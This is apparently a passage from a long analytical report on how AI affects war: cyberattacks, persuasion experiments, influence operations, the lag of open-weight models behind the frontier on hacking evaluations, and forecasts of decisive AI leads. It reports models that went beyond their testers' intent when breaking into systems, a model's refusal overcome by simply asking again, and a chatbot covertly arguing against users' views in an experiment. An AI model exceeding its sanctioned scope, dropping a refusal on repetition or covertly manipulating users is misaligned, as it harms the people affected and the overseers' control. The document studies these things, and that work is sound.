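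### Which limits could better AI relax?

AI seems most likely to improve the speed of cyber operations. A frontier model can now take over a hardened test network in less than a day, and real intruders using cheap models have gained privileged access within hours. If AI could cut 19 months of preparation to a few weeks, commanders could order attacks in response to events at the front. The hackers in Kostyuk and Zhukov's study struggled to respond to such events. Some preparation would still be slow because an intruder may have to stay hidden until the army is ready to take advantage of the attack.

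Intensity depends more on what the hacked computers control. Better AI would not stop an engineer from closing a switch by hand, while a missile can put a large transformer out of service for months. AI could still increase the total effect by attacking many places at once. Ukrainian engineers restored power after attacks on three electricity companies in 2015, but they might not have coped with attacks on thirty. Modest models might be enough for attacks on that scale if the companies were poorly protected.

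More capable AI could make cyberattacks easier or harder to control. A more capable model might predict an attack's side effects more accurately and be harder to detect, which would give an armed force good reason to want frontier AI. But the models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 went beyond what their testers intended. In war, an agent that mistakenly attacked a hospital or a neutral country's power grid could make new enemies for a desperate government.

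There is still no well-documented case in which AI-assisted hacking changed the course of a campaign in Ukraine or Iran. During Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, hackers calling themselves Predatory Sparrow said they had destroyed data at an Iranian state bank, and they also drained about $90 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. These attacks hurt Iran's financial system, but air strikes did far more to determine the course of the war.

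Hacking apparently helped the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Officials told the New York Times that a cyberattack had cut off power in Caracas during the operation, and that most residents soon had it back. This is closer to the combination of intensity and control that Maschmeyer considered so hard to achieve. It is unclear whether the hackers used AI. The United States had also spent months planning the raid and had special forces ready to use the darkness, whereas a losing state that caused the same blackout might have no troops to send.

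Such a state might get more from spying than from sabotage. One Russian-aligned operator whom Anthropic caught used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Otto, the operator copied mailboxes from makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent days working out how it was built. Russia could use such information to copy the system or learn what kind of decoy would fool it. The benefit might be a slightly lower hit rate for thousands of Ukrainian drones months later, which neither side could easily trace to a theft.

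## Persuasion experiments and propaganda campaigns

Propagandists seldom know whether they changed anyone's mind. Most research on AI propaganda measures effects that are easier to observe, such as how people answer a survey question just after reading an article.

A propaganda campaign needs *volume* (enough material), *force* (how far a message moves its readers' opinions) and *reach* (how many of the intended people see it). Most studies measure only force, according to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, although the effect on a population also depends on reach. A message that moves its readers by 10 points on a 100-point scale but reaches only 1 percent of a country moves average opinion by 0.1 points. A message that moves its readers by 1 point and reaches half the country moves average opinion by 0.5 points.

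### Volume

Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its busiest, during the 2016 American election. That took about 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model that takes ten seconds to write each text could produce 1,000 in under three hours.

An old model is good enough for propaganda. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, began using OpenAI's GPT-3 when the model was already well behind the frontier. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted GPT-3. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects after the switch, and in a survey experiment the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

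Repetition can also make propaganda somewhat more persuasive, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Propagandists have long exploited it by posting the same text from many accounts, but identical posts are easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when AI rewords the message each time. Rewording a paragraph is easy, so a better model would add little here.

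### Single messages

The first good measurement of persuasive force also used GPT-3. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took real articles from covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same claims. They then asked about 8,200 Americans whether they agreed with the claims. Agreement was 24.4 percent among people who had read no article, 47.4 percent after the real propaganda and 43.5 percent after GPT-3's. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement about 83 percent as much as the real ones did. A person could close the gap by improving the instructions or discarding weak articles.

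If GPT-3 was nearly as good as professionals, later models had limited room to improve on it. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages on 25,982 people. The messages covered ten American political issues and were written by 24 models of very different sizes. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase added about the same small amount. The models then at the frontier were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their remaining advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which most models can now do. A model therefore needs little capability to write a propaganda article, and additional capability makes the article only slightly more persuasive.

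### Conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, mostly to see what makes a chatbot persuasive. Talking to GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 percent further than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, the difference was 52 percent. Working back from the published figures, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10.1 points and one with GPT-4.5 by about 10.5, so the extra size seems to have added very little persuasive power.

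Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. The best strategy was to supply a lot of information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that such training can let a smaller open-weight model match or outperform a much larger frontier one. If so, a belligerent without access to a frontier model could train a smaller model instead. It would need records of many conversations and measurements of how much each one changed someone's mind, which may be harder to get than the model. AISI keeps most transcripts from its own persuasion research private, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

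Frontier models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The models outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. All seven were among the most capable models available, so something besides general capability must matter, most likely training.

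### Against champion debaters

The best evidence for frontier AI comes from a study that AISI supported. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged 18,978 typed conversations between paid volunteers and either a person or a chatbot, without telling the volunteers which they had. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who had time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. On British policy questions, the average shifts, compared with a chat about something unrelated, were as follows:

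| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

When volunteers could give away some or all of a £1 bonus, the AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

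Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Volunteers could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

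These results don't show that persuasion needs a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people with leading commercial models, including the ageing GPT-4o, but did not test small ones. A small model can write 300 words even faster than a leading one. It knows fewer facts and would invent more, which would be a serious fault in a staff officer's assistant but may hardly matter to a propagandist. Frontier models could still have an advantage in long exchanges with well-informed people, who might notice a small model contradicting itself.

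War propaganda also often aims to make people do something, such as surrender, enlist or protest, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found sizable effects on behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that changed behaviour. Giving people a lot of information, which made AI especially persuasive in arguments about policy, was less effective at getting them to take political action. The AI's charity appeals did rely on facts about what a donation would achieve, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than deserting an army.

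### Finding an audience

The experiments on persuasive force pay people to read or talk. A propagandist has to get people's attention some other way, so the effect may be much smaller in a real campaign.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

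The covert chatbot was less persuasive because it could only argue its case when users brought up the subject. People in a country at war would probably bring up the war far more often than most people bring up economic policy, so the covert effect might be larger there, though they might also hold firmer views about it. Either way, a government would first have to build or take over a chatbot used by millions of people in the enemy country, which is a much bigger undertaking than making an existing chatbot more persuasive.

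Open persuasion avoids the wait but needs willing listeners. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in the journal *Science*, describes a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If those 73 had each moved by 13 points, average opinion among the 8,000 would have moved by about 0.12 points. Doubling the number who agreed to talk would move the average as much as doubling the AI's effect on each listener, and might be easier.

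*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which Americans and Britons imagined a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue. They judged the campaign more harshly when it used AI and when it tried to persuade them. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

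*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to pay attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. Chatbots were cheaper, but not drastically so, and ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. More persuasive models have probably lowered the cost since then, though mainly by getting better at persuading people who are already paying attention, which chatbots already did well.

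### Russian and Iranian operations

Real campaigns have had the same trouble finding an audience. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists produce more text and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. In its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI described operations from China and found no evidence that they had reached a wide audience.

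OpenAI disclosed a Russian and an Iranian influence operation on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both did better than most. OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The Russians mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre there, whose local staff produced most of its material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. In Peru they impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring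 Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that news of one event reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from the country.

The operators used AI for little of this. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also used it for fake documents and scripts, but these were a minor part of the work. Impersonating a school authority requires nerve and local knowledge, and propagandists did such things long before language models existed.

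The Iranians relied on AI more. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles about the American war with Iran and to write pitches to editors, and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators' social media comments got few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write text that passed as authentic.

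This is the clearest case of a better model improving reach. Good English got the articles past editors and in front of their publications' readers. But in late 2026, a model hardly needs to be at the frontier to write fluent English. Once a text reads well enough to print, a more capable model will not increase a small website's readership.

The ratings don't show that a campaign changed people's minds either. A campaign scores highly when its stories spread and officials or fact-checkers respond. A denial shows that a government was worried, but it may also have persuaded people that the story was false.

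### Refusals and secrecy

Closed models give their makers some power over propagandists. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But propagandists can also use other companies' models. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it increasingly saw operators using models from several companies, including a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for another firm's video generator.

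A propagandist may not need AI to write the articles. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the community's website were copies of other people's work.

The people behind the Latin American campaign seem to have been based in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't allow access, so they used software that disguised their location. OpenAI could still read what they typed, including reports to their superiors that gave it an unusually full account of the operation. An open-weight model on their own computers would have written those reports well enough without letting an American company read them. For covert work, a less capable model may be the better choice even when a frontier model is available.

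### A country at war

People in a country at war already get more messages than they can read, and their government can often block foreign websites and jam broadcasts. Even if a message gets through, its effect fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that about 57 percent remained after five weeks. When researchers contacted the volunteers from the debating study again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. A government that wanted to wear down enemy morale over a year would have to keep reaching the same people.

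Fading matters less if the aim is to cause panic for a few hours, because a false order to retreat has to work only once. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, and Zelensky answered it the same day with a real one. A frontier model could make a far more convincing fake, but Zelensky could have answered that too by appearing in public and contradicting it. A convincing fake would be more dangerous if the leader were out of contact or the army's communications were down.

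Corrections also work against slower kinds of persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. Chatbots that had argued against a theory had a large influence on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while those that had promoted one had little. Propaganda that people believe but don't share will not spread far by itself. Corrections also have to reach people, however, and the experiment delivered one to everyone who was due to get it.

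If both sides use AI, their efforts may partly cancel out, as in the contest model. The side with the better AI would keep some advantage, but the small returns to model size suggest that the advantage would be modest unless one side also reached many more people.

None of these experiments or disclosed operations is evidence that AI-made propaganda has altered a military campaign. Some effects could have gone unnoticed, because opinion is hard to measure during a war and a small change in foreign support for one side would be hard to trace to a cause. Evidence from peacetime is also thin. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli accepts that AI beats expert humans in studies but finds no evidence that this has carried over to the real world. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta treats it as an open question whether propaganda campaigns influence public opinion,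 though AI can improve the quantity and quality of their output.

Propaganda has helped to win battles when circumstances made it believable. In 1991 aircraft from the American-led coalition dropped about 29 million simple leaflets on Iraqi troops, telling them how to surrender, and tens of thousands did. But the coalition had also been bombing those soldiers for weeks, which gave them a better reason to surrender than any leaflet could, and a losing state can't give its enemy's soldiers that kind of reason.

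A government that controls its people's television and can punish them for listening to anyone else can reach them more easily than it can reach people abroad. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft doctrine for influence campaigns and to help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. They used a frontier model for work that Iran's government had done for decades without one.

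## Measurements of how far open models trail the frontier

An old model is good enough to write propaganda, but only very recent models have broken into AISI's hardest test network. A belligerent that cannot get a frontier model for work as hard as that has to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. In most measurements, the wait is two to seven months, depending on which ability is measured and how.

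### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, researchers test an open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's parameters on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

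After an open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. If each new open leader starts two months behind and the next one takes four months to appear, the lag climbs from two months to six before it drops again, and averages four. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

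A small change in an open model's score can also change its lag a lot, because closed models improve in steps. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first closed model to do better was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have matched OpenAI's GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months.

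The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single set of tests can measure the gap over several years, because each test suits the models of its own era. *How far behind are open models?*, an online essay, points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky, which would exaggerate the lag. The errors are not always large, though. The essay and Raschka used different tests, and both estimate a lag of about 4.3 months for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

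Even an accurate estimate of the lag doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

### General ability

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the best open models had been four months behind in general ability, on average, since January. Epoch had found a lag of three months in October 2025.

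Open models' average lag across 18 separate tests stayed just under five months throughout the period Dborin (2026) examined in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. For that reason, Dborin did not believe the forecast in the title, which came from extending the trend on one popular index until the lag reached zero. On the forecast date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

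Open models may be further behind on real work than on tests. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built furniture.

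The largest open models need several expensive chips, so a unit with a single computer has to use a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. The engineer Ahmad Osman gave a less favourable forecast in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), predicting that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one such card in late 2027. Since GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the frontier, the model on the card would then be almost two years behind. Such a model could still help a brigade headquarters that has lost its internet connection, but the card draws far more power than a small attack drone can spare.

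### Hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed study of a single ability. It covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model made five attempts at 70 narrow hacking tasks and also attacked cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps.

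| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Closed model it matched on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | None tested; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost of a run of 100 million tokens | About $46 | $1.19 |

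AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones falls outside the four-to-seven-month estimate, but AISI gives less weight to cyber ranges like this one because it has few of them. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks were at expert level, so they are a poor guide to whether open models are keeping up on the hardest work. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its set-up to get their best performance.

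The same long run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model. For that price an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times, though repetition doesn't help against a network that always stops it. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

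Epoch's figure is similar, at six to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April. The leading closed models had already reached 171. Mantell and Stewart note that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

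In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

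Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. Evaluators gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Full success meant writing an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models did this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it for none. A belligerent that planned around a lag of "about five months" would have underestimated how far Kimi K3 trailed in exploit writing, one of the most important skills. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot later published its parameters, TechInformed reports.

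### From months to ability

How much less a trailing model can do depends on its lag and the pace of progress. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, the longest task that a model *m* months behind can complete is shorter by a factor of 2^(m/d). In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months for hacking tasks. At that rate, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, so when the leading model can complete tasks that take an expert 24 hours, the trailing model can complete tasks that take an expert about 10 hours.

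The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's estimate was still eight months in November 2025, while METR, a research group that tests AI on software engineering, estimated 4.2 months for that work. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the 4.7-month trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. The last column below assumes a faster trend, with an invented doubling time of three months.

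| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times shorter | 1.6 times shorter | 2 times shorter |
| 6 months | 1.7 times shorter | 2.4 times shorter | 4 times shorter |
| 12 months | 2.8 times shorter | 5.9 times shorter | 16 times shorter |

When frontier progress speeds up, open models can trail by fewer months and still fall further behind in ability. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, open models that trail by eight months, a typical lag in AISI's 2025 results, are limited to tasks 3.3 times shorter. If it doubles every three months, open models that trail by only five and a half months are limited to tasks 3.6 times shorter. AISI warned that its July result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

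### How much of the catching up is copying?

Distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model's answers, is one reason the lag is short. Anyone with a subscription can collect the answers, so export controls on chips do not prevent distillation.

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation, or learning from a finished model, probably accounts for a significant part of China's progress. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent, so Chinese companies can do less of the trial and error that leads to new abilities. Distillation lets them skip much of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests.

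If Anthropic is right about the accounts, the companies wanted Claude's answers, but this doesn't show how much the answers helped. Elbaum concedes that distillation's share of the progress is hard to measure. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and no Chinese company seems to have published such a comparison. Elbaum also compares the $600 that Stanford researchers spent making a student model in 2023 with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. This is weaker evidence of savings than it looks, because the researchers started from Llama, which Meta had already paid to train, and the $600 covered only the last stage, in which they used an OpenAI model's answers to teach it to follow instructions.

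Kimi K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why it is so far behind at writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs would see few good exploits. It is equally possible that Moonshot put less effort into that skill.

The dispute matters for predicting the lag. If Chinese companies owe most of their progress to copying American models, American companies could lengthen the lag by catching fraudulent accounts or releasing their models to fewer customers. These measures would achieve little if the progress comes mostly from the Chinese companies' own research.

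### Fixed targets and moving enemies

A short lag has opposite implications for targets that stay the same and targets that change. If the target stays the same, an attacker who relies on open models only has to wait. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach hacking ability comparable to that of today's best closed models during 2027. The newer of the two models that solved Zero Energy came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between March and June 2027. A power company that still has its 2026 defences by then will be exposed to anyone who can download the model and pay for the computers to run it.

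Open-weight models have already written working exploits for easier targets. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the position of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies as being that nobody could still restrict powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users. Kimi K3 failed to write a full exploit the following month, which suggests that this view was premature for the hardest work, but it reasonably described the trend.

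Open models help less against an enemy who keeps improving. By the time an open model can solve Zero Energy, a defender with access to closed models will have had something better for months and may have used it to find and repair the same weaknesses. In the contest model, only the ratio of the two sides' strengths counts. With a constant six-month lag and a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader's AI can always complete tasks 2.4 times longer than the follower's can, so the follower's disadvantage does not shrink as both sides improve.

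### The lag and the length of wars

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 44 days in 2020, and Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 lasted 12 days. Wars that short end before an open model can catch up with the frontier, so both sides have to fight with the AI they had at the start.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began before ChatGPT existed and has lasted more than four and a half years, about nine times as long as a six-month lag between closed and open models. A country that had no access to closed models during that time could have used open equivalents of all but the most recent ones. Even the 22-month campaign for Pokrovsk was long enough for closed models available at its start to have open equivalents well before its end. A losing state benefits only if it can hold out until the open equivalents are released, and even then its enemy can download the same models.

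Armies also take time to put a model to use, and this delay can be longer than the lag between open models and the frontier. Suppose one army takes an open model that is six months behind and has it working a month later, while its enemy gets the latest closed model but needs a year to connect it to classified networks. When each army starts using its model, the first is seven months behind the frontier and the second is twelve months behind. The American military first publicly confirmed that Grok was running in Maven about three months after rejecting Claude, so such delays can cancel out much of a head start.

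### Why the lag could widen

All these measurements compare open models with closed ones that the public or selected customers could already use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If developers keep their best systems private for longer, the true lag will grow without changing the published one, and rivals will be unable to distil those systems.

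Governments could deliberately widen the gap between open models and the models they use themselves. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to pay developers for a period of exclusive use before they release an important model. Elbaum concedes that such a deal would be hard to negotiate, since a company that delays a release may lose customers and staff to its competitors. An executive order has already set up a voluntary scheme that gives federal agencies access to models up to 30 days before release. If open models then take six months to match the public version, they will be up to seven months behind what the government is using.

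The leaders also have an advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that the amount added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the shares stay the same, the absolute difference will grow just as fast. But chips alone don't determine the lag. Amazon has plenty of chips, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out in December 2026, much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

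The lag would widen fastest if the companies that publish the best open models stopped doing so. Alibaba, another Chinese company, has published the parameters of many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only as a service. Other companies might do the same to earn more money, or because their government wants to keep foreigners from getting strong hacking models. A belligerent could keep using the last good model it had downloaded, but it would fall another month behind the frontier with each month that passed.

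## Forecasts and expert judgement about more advanced AI

Being six months behind the frontier may hurt a country at war far more in a few years than it does now. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI would soon speed up science so much that a country with a lead of a few years, or perhaps only a few months, could overpower any rival. If that is right, the wars in Ukraine and Iran are a poor guide to how much frontier AI will matter, because its largest effects have not happened yet.

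Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before founding an investment firm focused on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called his essay series useful but noted that it relies on a lot of speculation and projection.

### From faster research to a decisive lead

Two works from 2025 start from similar expectations. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells the story of a fictional company whose AI advances within a year from automating programming to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. The story draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt (whose companies make the Bumblebee and Hornet drones), treats one state's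 dominance through AI as so dangerous that rivals would act to prevent it.

The full argument has four steps, and each needs a premise that could be false:

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and improves much faster | A shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back much |
| Better AI speeds up other sciences | Laboratory work and tests on real equipment don't hold it back much |
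| Research yields weapons or defences the other side cannot match | The leader can build enough of them before rivals find countermeasures |
| A small lead becomes decisive | Rivals cannot steal the AI, sabotage it or deter the leader |

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner defends the first step. He argues that AI could do AI research without robots or a chemistry laboratory because the work happens on computers. He expected a leading company to be able to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who might make a decade of progress in a year. Algorithms had been getting roughly three times as efficient each year, so a decade of progress would make them about 100,000 times as efficient.

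The researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections. Aschenbrenner accepts that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, but he expects AI to get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by choosing better experiments and making fewer mistakes. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90 percent of the work.

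Aschenbrenner models the later steps on the Gulf War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Biddle put much of this down to badly prepared Iraqi positions. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead in 1991.

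A six-month lead in AI would equal a technological lead of only five years, much less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive, but this depends on particular weapons, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. Hacking is the most plausible of these because it needs no factories, and the newest models have taken over a test network that a model only months older could not.

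### What OpenAI's interviewees expected

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, make a more cautious case for the importance of frontier AI. They wrote the paper at OpenAI, which sells frontier models. They thank 18 people for speaking with them, including former generals, White House officials and heads of weapons laboratories, as well as OpenAI's chief economist. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict how AI would affect security.

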